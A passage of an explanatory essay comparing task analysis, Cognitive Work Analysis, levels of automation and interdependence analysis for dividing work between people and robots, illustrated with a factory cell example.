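| 3.2 Wait for D to stop | – | D's power reading falls to zero |
| 3.3 Direct the three shuttles to B | – | Each shuttle confirms its target |
| 4. Watch power and progress | Repeat until the third product is finished | Both readings stay within their limits |

A programmer could turn most of this directly into software. The plan for operation 3 prevents B from starting before D has stopped, and specifies what to do if D takes too long. The feedback column also reminds the designer to specify how anyone will know that D has stopped, which might otherwise be forgotten. If D reports its power only every 15 seconds, the software may lose much of the available time waiting for the reading.

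The decision ladder for the same breakdown contains less of this detail. Its procedure step covers only which steps are necessary and in what order. But the ladder separates the facts that sensors can supply from the priorities that a person has to set, and its question about options has no fixed list of answers.

Suppose B has only two components left. An actor following the task analysis would send it all three products, and the third would get stuck. The ladder lists stocks among the information to gather and includes a step for considering what is possible. An actor working through it could send one product to C immediately, which brings the cell to 60 units, and the other two to B once D stops. That would work as long as D stopped within 60 seconds. The analyst could add this branch to the task analysis, but would have to think of the shortage first. With the ladder, the programmer would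 still have to give the software a way to come up with the plan.

A version of hierarchical task analysis for teams shows who tells whom what, which neither the table nor the ladder does. Annett and his colleagues applied it to the anti-submarine team in a warship's operations room, and noted the teamwork that each operation required. In one operation, the team checks whether a suspected submarine is really a charted feature, such as a wreck or a pipeline. The sonar operator informs the sonar director, who confers with the principal warfare officer. Others then plot the position, check the radar and look in that direction, and all of them report back. A similar note for operation 3.2 would require D to tell both the supervisor and B that it had stopped. Such notes are more useful than an unannotated decision ladder for specifying messages between a person and a machine.

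### Known events and existing devices

Supporters of Cognitive Work Analysis argue that a list of tasks suits only the events the analyst expected and the equipment people already use. In *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System*, Reitsma, Van Paassen and Mulder (2019) apply the first point to airline flights, where weather, traffic, technical faults and airport problems combine in too many ways for anyone to write a checklist for each combination.

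Rasmussen's example of baking bread illustrates this. A recipe gives the right result only if the starting conditions are right and nothing disturbs the baking. The recipe has no correction if somebody places another tray above the bread, but a cook who watches the bread and adjusts can still get the intended result.

The argument is stronger against checklists than against hierarchical task analysis. Annett starts with goals because people reach the same goal by different routes, and he tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should. His operations also include feedback, such as a cook turning down the heat when the crust darkens too quickly. However, the analyst still has to write each branch of the plan in advance, so the method covers only contingencies that somebody has imagined. The decision ladder has a milder form of the same weakness, since analysts draw it for a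 recurring situation. Cognitive Work Analysis's advantage in an unforeseen event comes mainly from the abstraction hierarchy.

The dependence on existing devices matters most when nobody has worked with the machine. Annett replies that few designs are totally new, so the analyst can study a comparable system. The analyst can also stop dividing operations before they refer to particular equipment, as Thomas Ormerod recommends.

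For the Valenciennes cell, an analyst might study an older factory in which a dispatcher assigns each product to a robot. The goal "each product reaches a suitable robot" would still apply in the new cell without a dispatcher, and is nearly the same as the routing function in the abstraction hierarchy. Task analysis therefore does not have to preserve the old division of work. But nobody in the older factory had to work out why shuttles were avoiding an idle robot, so the analysis would miss one of the supervisor's hardest new jobs. A model of the work domain would also miss that job unless the analyst modelled the attraction rule as well. It would, however, link every robot to the cell's overall energy limit, which would prompt the analyst to ask who could see the total energy use.

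Cognitive task analysis has more trouble with new machines because it needs people who are good at the job. Sanderson says that the data must come from qualified people who face authentic demands and use representative tools. David Woods and his colleagues get around part of the problem with "staged worlds", which keep the work authentic while making it more efficient to study. The emulated cell at Valenciennes could have served as a staged world if experienced production supervisors had used it instead of students.

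Designers can also combine task analysis with role-play, as in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025). If a person plays the robot, the designers can observe the interaction before they build anything. But the person will understand a glance or a half-finished sentence that might mean nothing to the real robot, so the designers should restrict that person to information the robot's sensors could provide.

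### Training, procedures and errors

Even if a display shows the constraints well, a new supervisor needs to learn how to start the cell, and an emergency procedure has to state what to do first. Task methods meet these needs, which is the best reply to criticism of them. Shepherd's analysis of the checkout, for instance, has a column of training notes, which record that some cashiers were not skilled at asking customers whether they wanted help with packing and that cashiers needed more training to identify forged money.

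Annett also describes a study of a newly commissioned nuclear power station, in which analysts identified 56 critical tasks to assess workload. The solutions combined changes to the interface, staffing and automation. In air traffic control, R. Crawley broke the work down only as far as tasks that controllers could judge as especially demanding or satisfying, and used their judgements to consider what to automate. A designer who looked only at workload might automate the tasks that people most enjoy.

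Each kind of plan also tends to lead to different errors. People forget steps in long sequences they seldom practise. When a plan depends on a condition, they may apply the wrong rule or apply the right rule to the wrong object. When they must do two things at once, they may become distracted or overloaded.

A designer can apply this to the breakdown line by line. If the supervisor skips operation 3.2, B starts too early and the cell draws 70 units. If the supervisor redirects the wrong shuttle, a product that was on time may become late. While redirecting shuttles in operation 3, the supervisor may miss the rising power reading in operation 4. The designer could prevent the first mistake by making the software hold B back until D stops. A map that permits many ways of working does not produce a list of these errors, because each one is a departure from a particular way of working.

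Baber and Stanton's method for predicting errors, which Annett summarises, covers both the task and its surroundings. It combines a hierarchical task analysis of what the person does with a diagram of the states a product can be in, to find actions that would move the product into a dangerous state. In the cell, B and D both working at 70 units would be a state to block. The task analysis shows how the supervisor could cause it, and the energy limit is why it is unacceptable.

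### Direct comparisons

Researchers have seldom applied both methods to the same problem. Christopher Miller and Kim Vicente did so with Shepherd's version of hierarchical task analysis and Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy. They compared the information requirements each produced for a display and found that the two sets differed but complemented each other.

In the cell, for example, a task analysis would require a signal that D had stopped, given when the supervisor needed to redirect the shuttles. A model of the work domain would require a constant display of the spare power and the robots that affect it. The signal alone would let the supervisor follow the plan, but the supervisor would struggle to make a new one. A supervisor with only the power display could make a new plan but might carry it out in the wrong order.

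*Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues, 2007) reports a later study of a petrochemical production process, in which Miller and Vicente both took part. The researchers used both kinds of analysis, combined the requirements and designed a graphical interface from them. Each method again contributed requirements that the other did not. The study goes further than a comparison of lists because it shows that designers can fit both sets into one interface for an industrial process. Vicente's role is also significant because his book set out the five phases, and here he helped to put task-based requirements back into the design.

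Salmon and colleagues compared analyses of a software tool for planning military helicopter missions, looking at each method's theory, procedure and resulting models. The analyses were entirely different, but the team judged their outputs highly complementary and recommended using both methods on the same system. In *Using cognitive work analysis to explore activity allocation within military domains*, Jenkins, Stanton and Salmon describe one way the fourth phase contributes to the design of mission planning systems. Its description of constraints helps designers divide functions between groups and raises questions about what information the groups must exchange.

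These studies agree that the methods are complementary, but some researchers worked on more than one of them, and two methods that produce different lists of requirements will nearly always look complementary. A designer who can afford only one analysis needs to know how many important requirements the second would add, and whether they would improve anyone's performance. To find out, researchers would need to give supervisors displays based on each method alone and on both together, then test the supervisors' performance on routine work, known faults and unexpected events.

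#### Two methods for flight decisions

Reitsma and colleagues had already rejected a task-based approach for airline flights, so they instead compared two ways of designing a display from a model of the work domain, ecological interface design and Applied Cognitive Work Analysis. William Elm and Scott Potter introduced Applied Cognitive Work Analysis in 2003 as a more practical method for engineers.

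The second method replaces the five-level hierarchy with a network. Each block contains a goal and the process that achieves it, and the analyst can add as many blocks as necessary. Four further steps lead from the network to a display. Applied to the energy limit at Valenciennes, the method might work like this:

1. One block has the goal of staying within the limit and describes how the robots' work uses power.
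2. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether another robot can start.
3. This judgement requires the spare power, which the software has to calculate from the limit and the current total.
4. The display must let the supervisor compare the spare power with what each idle robot would draw.
5. The designer draws the spare power as a bar, with marks for B at 20 units and C at 10.

Anyone who later wondered why the bar had those marks could trace them back to the goal. Reitsma and colleagues preferred this method partly because it made such tracing possible. They found that ecological interface design gave little guidance on which variables to display, so the choice depended on the analyst's intuition.

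They preferred the network to the abstraction hierarchy mainly because it is more flexible and easier to extend. They had trouble fitting airline flights into the hierarchy because efficiency depends partly on satisfied customers, who want to arrive safely and on time, and this leads back to the purpose of the flight. The network allows such loops. The second level of the hierarchy was also difficult because it mixed laws of physics with matters such as comfort and compliance. They thought few experts would mention thermal laws if asked how a flight achieves its purpose.

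Their preference is based on their attempt to model the case, and they did not test pilots using the resulting displays. They acknowledge that ecological interface design has a record of improving performance, whereas Applied Cognitive Work Analysis has not been proven to work. The comparison is therefore better evidence about ease of modelling than about the quality of the final design. The second step of Applied Cognitive Work Analysis, which lists what an operator must monitor, judge or control, reintroduces something close to a task analysis. A designer may find the method easier partly because it separates the work domain from the tasks less strictly.

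### Practical limits

#### Time and training

Naikar, who has helped develop Cognitive Work Analysis, says it is hard to learn and to perform well, and that this has limited its adoption. Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2012) point to the time analysts spend on interviews, documents and observation when they model a work domain.

Hierarchical task analysis also takes considerable time and training. Annett describes an experiment in which nine engineering students received up to four hours of training and practice in 11 common methods. When they used each method to evaluate a car radio a week later, hierarchical task analysis took the longest. In another study, students who had learned its main features analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, and many could not construct an adequate hierarchy. Better training improved the results but did not remove all the problems. Since beginners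 struggled with such simple tasks, a designer should be cautious about choosing hierarchical task analysis for a factory just because it looks easier than Cognitive Work Analysis. The studies do not show which of the two takes more effort for the same system.

Reusing an analysis can save effort. Cummings and colleagues examined whether they could generalise a hybrid method across two domains to produce a common set of display requirements. A factory adding a second cell could similarly reuse much of its model of component supply, but it would have to check whether the new cell had constraints of its own.

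Software could also help analysts move quickly between recordings and their interpretations. Sanderson says analysts need to do this, but concluded in 2017 that robust tools for it did not yet exist. Current language models could do much of the first sorting of interviews and manuals. The analyst would still have to check the resulting categories against the recordings, because a mistake at this stage could affect every model built later in the analysis.

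#### Agreement between analysts

*Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compares models of two military command and control environments that teams had built independently. The models had similar content and types of entries, which suggests that analysts can agree on the basic purposes and constraints.

Some of the differences came from the scope and detail of the models, and others from more basic choices, such as how to treat sensors and how to represent certain abstract constraints. The choice about sensors could have practical consequences at Valenciennes. A model that shows only the power drawn by each robot leaves out the possibility that the reading is wrong. Including the power meter in the model makes it easier to see that a faulty meter could make the whole cell exceed its limit.

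The comparison is not a strict test of reliability because the teams modelled different environments. A stricter test would be to give several analysts the same documents and access to workers, and count the requirements their specifications share.

Hierarchical task analysts also vary in how they apply the method. In a survey cited by Annett, Ainsworth and Marshall found that only half of the studies specified a stopping rule, a third used no diagrams, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how they had derived them. The most insightful analyses seemed to come from the people with the most experience in human factors. Annett recommends checking the analysis repeatedly with designers, managers and operators, and testing the resulting recommendations, though he admits that analysts rarely report such tests.

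#### Missing phases

Few published accounts document all five phases of Cognitive Work Analysis in a real application, so the Valenciennes team's choice of three is fairly typical. Naikar says the methods for the phases after the first need much more work, so an analyst who continues has less guidance when the analysis reaches questions about people and machines.

Another reason may be the data required. According to Rauffet's overview, analysts can model the work domain from documents and expert reviews, but to model strategies and cooperation they need to study how people decide, interact and communicate. This takes a lot of resources in an existing workplace and is difficult for one that does not exist yet.

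Even when analysts use the later ideas, those ideas may not influence the design. Reitsma and colleagues cite a review by McIlroy and Stanton, who found that few designers of ecological displays applied the distinction between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based control, although it is one of the two foundations of ecological interface design.

Using only part of the method is reasonable if the omitted phases would not affect the decision at hand. A company that wants a better energy display may need little beyond the first phase, but one that wants ground robots to negotiate deliveries needs more, because the model of the work domain does not specify who may refuse a request. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule can guide the choice. If a mistake about authority or communication is both likely and serious, the analyst should continue to the fourth phase, even if that means modelling the machinery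 in less detail.

#### Timing

An abstraction hierarchy does not show when something matters. Reitsma and colleagues point out that a crew does not use the landing gear while cruising but depends on it for landing. Some analysts have entered flight phases as functions, although they are periods in which the goals change. The activity template in the second phase of Cognitive Work Analysis separates such periods but does not show how long anything takes. The standard allocation diagrams are also static, so *Designing sociotechnical systems* (Rauffet and colleagues, 2015) added a tool for dividing the work differently as the situation changes.

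Hierarchical task analysis handles order much better, but not duration. In the plan for the breakdown, D must stop before B starts, but the 40-second limit came from a separate calculation of how fast B works. To find out whether a supervisor will have time to respond, a designer has to add measurements or a simulation to either method.

Another option is to combine methods that describe how functions affect each other during work. In *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* (2023), Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues did this for a warehouse with mobile robots. They used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which the analyst describes each function by up to six aspects, including its input, output, preconditions and timing. The output of one function can supply any of the other aspects of another function. The team drew a model from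 documents, then compared it with how people actually worked. They also added missing functions that would have solved a problem.

Adriaensen and colleagues then used a second technique, interdependence analysis, to examine whether the actors in each linked pair could observe, predict and direct each other. This technique originally used hierarchical task analysis to compare possible designs. They replaced the hierarchical task analysis with Hollnagel's method because they wanted to study prototypes and robots already in operation.

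In the production cell, "direct the three shuttles to B" would have "D has stopped" as a precondition and the 40-second limit as its timing. An analyst examining the link between the supervisor and D would then find that the supervisor can make D less attractive to other shuttles but has no command that makes D stop. The designers would have to add such a command or accept that the plan might fail.

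Adriaensen and colleagues did not combine their approach with Cognitive Work Analysis, so a designer who wanted the benefits of both would have to connect them. Their approach also relies on observing how people work with the robots. For a machine that has not been built yet, the designer would have to base the links on assumptions and correct them after people had used a prototype.

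## Comparison with methods made for dividing work between people and machines

Adriaensen and colleagues took interdependence analysis from coactive design, a method that starts with the question of who does what. Two older tools, a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better and a ten-level scale of automation, start with the same question. With all three, the designer considers the machine much sooner than with Cognitive Work Analysis, which leaves that question until its fourth phase, a delay that needs to be justified.

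### The Fitts list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that compared people and machines in eleven statements. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

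A designer who applies the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. This gives a sensible first division of work for the production cell, in which the production robots count their components, the ground robots carry them, and the supervisor decides what to do when a pallet blocks the aisle.

The report warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and noted that no one had yet built one that could reason inductively. Programs that learn from examples now do this routinely, so parts of the list are out of date.

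The Fitts list still has defenders. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) treat it as a scientific theory that explains the choices designers have already made, rather than a tool for making new ones. They argue that it gives a simple account of the main pattern, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They object that theories of how people and machines complement each other do not tell an engineer whether to automate anything. They also cite Lintern's argument that researchers who abandon function allocation cannot expect to engage with engineers.

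This defence implies a major limitation, because a theory that explains why ground robots carry components does not help a designer decide what a robot should tell the supervisor when it is running late.

### Ten levels of automation

The Fitts list offers only a person or a machine for each function. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the steps in between while studying the remote control of underwater robots. They did not think the devices of the time could work alone in such a demanding setting, and wanted some of the benefits of automation without requiring full autonomy. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the short version that most researchers now use. In outline, it runs as follows:

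1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
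9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program selects that.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

The scale is useful for a single decision. In the breakdown example, the supervisor may have only 15 seconds to check the plan to pause robot D. If the supervisor is busy, software at level 5 keeps waiting and one product finishes late. Software at level 6 pauses D when the time runs out, even if a manager has just promised D's product to a customer. The designer has to decide which mistake would be worse.

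The levels are less reliable as a measure of the machine's influence. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a computer that filters the options has considerable power if the person cannot see what it left out. A planning program might show the supervisor two plans, neither of which pauses D. Although this is only level 3, the program has in effect determined that D will keep running.

A single scale also mixes together two meanings of "autonomy", self-sufficiency and self-direction. A ground robot that drives without help is self-sufficient, but it has little self-direction if it goes only where the supervisor sends it.

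Sheridan and Verplank's original table had separate columns for what the person and the computer do, with arrows between them, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers dropped the columns and applied the levels to whole systems. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

### One person, one machine, one task

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises both tools for directing designers to one person, one machine and one isolated task. In the resupply example, no level describes the exchange between the two ground robots, because no person takes part in it. A designer could choose a level for every decision the supervisor shares with a machine, and the two ground robots could still make the same delivery.

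Naikar and her colleagues also distinguish an actor's inherent abilities from what it can do in particular circumstances. For example, the supervisor may be the best judge of which delivery matters most, but not while steering a ground robot around a pallet. They question most of the scale as well. Up to level 6, the person must be able to judge the machine's suggestions, which even chess grandmasters sometimes cannot do in time. From level 7, the machine acts without approval, but software trained on data can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

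These are good reasons not to design a whole factory with the list or the scale, but both remain useful. Naikar and her colleagues accept that designers still have to consider the relative strengths of people and machines. Some limits, such as a ground robot's inability to measure stocks, apply no matter how freely the actors organise themselves.

They also acknowledge that studies using the levels have measured how automation affects workload and situation awareness. These studies found that people who only supervise automation struggle to notice a fault, understand it and intervene effectively. The fourth phase of Cognitive Work Analysis has no comparable body of experiments, perhaps partly because a level is much easier to vary in an experiment than a diagram of thousands of possible arrangements. The Valenciennes team could have used the scale this way by giving different groups of students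 a planning aid at levels 2, 4 and 6.

More recent research considers changing the allocation during work and treating machines as teammates. According to Naikar and her colleagues, most of this research still relies on levels of automation and examines one person working with one machine.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that dividing up tasks leaves out the coordination that joint work requires. They define interdependence as the relationships that actors rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A hard dependency is essential to the activity. For example, a robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with a heavier box. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do better, such as telling a teammate that you are running late. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams differ from good ones mainly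 in how they handle soft dependencies.

Meeting one dependency can create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get past obstacles then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

Designers support these relationships by giving the actors three properties:

- **Observability:** others can see the relevant parts of an actor's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings.
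- **Predictability:** others can rely on an actor's behaviour when they plan their own.
- **Directability:** actors can influence each other, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

#### Building the table

The designer starts with a hierarchical task analysis and lists the knowledge, skills and other abilities that each subtask requires. The next columns set out possible teams. In each team, one actor performs the subtask and the others may support it. The designer colours every entry:

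| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Can supply something the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

An orange supporter indicates a hard dependency, and a yellow or green one indicates a soft dependency. If every supporter is red, the performer has to work alone, so the designer must make it reliable.

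Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot built by Terrence Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help, which led to three requirements: the person had to see the obstacle, their answer had to change what the robot did, and the robot had to ask reliably before going on. Fong met all three with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

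#### A test in a robotics competition

Johnson and colleagues used the method in 2013 for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow network. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but the replay often failed. The interdependence table helped explain why. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator go through the script step by step, and later also change, repeat or skip steps. Over five attempts at the hose task, the operator ran about 50 scripts, half of them without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

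The team won with 52 of 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. This is good evidence that designers can build an effective system from an interdependence table, but it does not show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in their engineers and software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. Their system also paired one operator with one robot, so the competition did not test the method on a larger group.

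#### Three rows for the resupply task

The following rows apply the method to the earlier resupply example, in which the production robots can send requests to two ground robots. The entries are illustrative.

| Subtask | Performer | Supporters | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that production robot B will run out | B (yellow: it detects a faster pace only after working at it) | Planning software (yellow: it has a list of the products going to B) | B's stock and rate of use; products on their way | B sends its request early enough for the slowest delivery | The software can correct B's expected rate of use |
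| Choose who will deliver | Either ground robot (orange: it cannot measure stocks or the other's progress) | Production robots and the other ground robot (orange: they supply those facts); supervisor (yellow: may know of a promise to a customer) | Run-out times; position, load and current job of both ground robots | Each ground robot keeps its job until both confirm a swap | Ground robots can propose swaps; the supervisor can set priorities |
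| Get past a pallet in the aisle | The delivering ground robot (orange: it can stop but has no way round) | Supervisor (orange: can steer by remote control) | Video of the pallet; the robot's position; time until B runs out | The robot stays still until the supervisor takes over | The supervisor can take control and hand it back |

The first row contains a soft dependency that a designer could easily miss. When robot A breaks down, B speeds up and will run out in 80 seconds, while a delivery takes 65. If B can detect the new pace only by timing its next operation, it will send its request 20 seconds after the breakdown and stand idle for 5 seconds. A message from the planning software at the moment of the breakdown would prevent this.

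The pallet needs another entry, in which the supervisor drives and the ground robot provides support by stopping for anyone the supervisor has not seen. The supervisor must then be able to predict when the robot will stop.

### Is Cognitive Work Analysis too evasive?

Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues found Cognitive Work Analysis "a little too evasive" for analysing all the possible interactions between actors. They were referring to their own application of the method, and their evidence was that the students wanted the machines to cooperate more. The three rows help separate the method's limits from the team's choices.

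Cognitive Work Analysis can supply much of the information in the table. The diagram of work organisation possibilities shows who could perform each subtask. The decision ladder lists the information needed at each step, which covers most of what has to be observable. The six criteria for dividing work include access to controls, which covers part of what has to be directable.

However, none of the standard diagrams prompts the analyst to specify that a stopped ground robot must stay still, or that it must keep its job until both robots confirm a swap. The diagrams also show which actors could do a job, but not which of them would perform it and which would support. The complaint is therefore fair about predictability and support.

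The team made the problem worse by colouring the human pink and all the machines yellow. Because the shuttles, production robots and ground robots shared one colour, the diagram could not show that a production robot might need to deal with a ground robot, which was the missing link the students noticed. The team also acknowledged that its approach to allocation was static. The team would probably have found the missing link before the experiment if it had given each kind of machine its own colour and considered who else could dispatch the ground robots.

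### What the table lacks without an analysis of the work

An interdependence table has a different weakness. Before filling it in, the designer needs a task analysis, a list of team members and their abilities, and a description of the expected situation. If the task analysis omits something, the table will omit it too.

Suppose the managers cancel the order for the products waiting at B. The ground robots and the supervisor could still observe, predict and direct each other perfectly while delivering components that nobody needs. No column in the table records what a delivery is for. The abstraction hierarchy links the supply of components to the products that the cell has to finish, so a designer could see that cancelling the order should also cancel the delivery.

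The table can also become very large. With *n* actors, each subtask has *n* possible performers, each with *n* − 1 possible supporters, so it needs *n*² entries. The supervisor, the planning software, two ground robots and seven production robots would need 121 entries per subtask. Treating the production robots as one actor reduces this to 25. The designer can shorten the table further by using the fourth phase to rule out actors who could never do the subtask.

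A designer could combine the methods by taking the rows from the functions in the work domain model, the required information from the decision ladder and the performers from the fourth phase. The designer would then add the supporters and the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Each row would show everyone who contributes to a subtask, whereas a cooperation grid covers one pair of actors.

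### Reviews and methods from 2025 and 2026

Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, mapped 149 papers and analysed 17 in detail. The frameworks they describe include coactive design and a program that redistributes tasks according to a person's workload. Researchers had tested several of these frameworks only in simulation. Cognitive Work Analysis is not among the frameworks described, but they searched for phrases such as "human-machine teaming", so they could easily have missed studies that use other terms.

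*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) is a larger review, covering 104 empirical studies of people working with AI. It concludes that designers should help people and robots coordinate their actions over time instead of only dividing functions between them. This supports the reasoning behind coactive design, but the reviewers did not formally assess the studies' quality because their methods varied too much for a single scoring system. A substantial share of the studies used games, and the reviewers want more long-term research in real workplaces.

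Good coordination does not guarantee that the person has a reasonable job. Zinsli and colleagues therefore design the person's role before the interface. They argue that even a good interface cannot make up for a role that nobody could perform, such as checking a system that processes far more data than a person can. In their method, analysts first describe how people do the work now, then design the roles of the person and the AI, and finally design how the two will collaborate.

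In the second step, they rate each proposed role as low, medium or high on two criteria: how regularly the person uses the knowledge the work requires, and whether the person can learn by gaining experience, reflecting on it and testing improvements.

The example is a fictitious company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. If AI analysed all the project data, the staff could lose the understanding they need to check its conclusions and plan a system. In the final design, people therefore do that analysis. When the staff plan a system, they propose the options and the AI lists evidence for and against each one.

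These ratings would complement the colours in an interdependence table, which describe what actors can do now. Remote driving, for example, would get a low rating for regular use from the start, so the designers could plan practice before the supervisor's skill declined.

The Swiss method is harder to apply to a new kind of factory because it begins with existing work. Zinsli and colleagues are still evaluating it in a European project on electricity networks, railways and air traffic.

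### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the designer still has to decide:

| Design question | Better choice | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions look worth automating? | Fitts list, updated for current machines | It ignores circumstances and shared work |
| How far may software take one decision before a person has to act? | Levels of automation | They leave out other actors and tasks |
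| What must known actors see, expect and influence in each other's work? | Interdependence analysis | It needs a good account of the tasks first |
| Will people keep the knowledge that their role requires? | The method of Zinsli and colleagues | It starts from existing work, and its evaluation is unfinished |
| What is the work for, what limits apply, and who else could do it? | Cognitive Work Analysis | It takes time and leaves many exchanges unspecified |

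A company that adds one ground robot to a cell it already understands could probably manage with an interdependence table for the deliveries. If the company is planning a new cell and has not decided whether to have ground robots or a supervisor, it should start with Cognitive Work Analysis, because it does not yet know which tasks and actors to put in the table.
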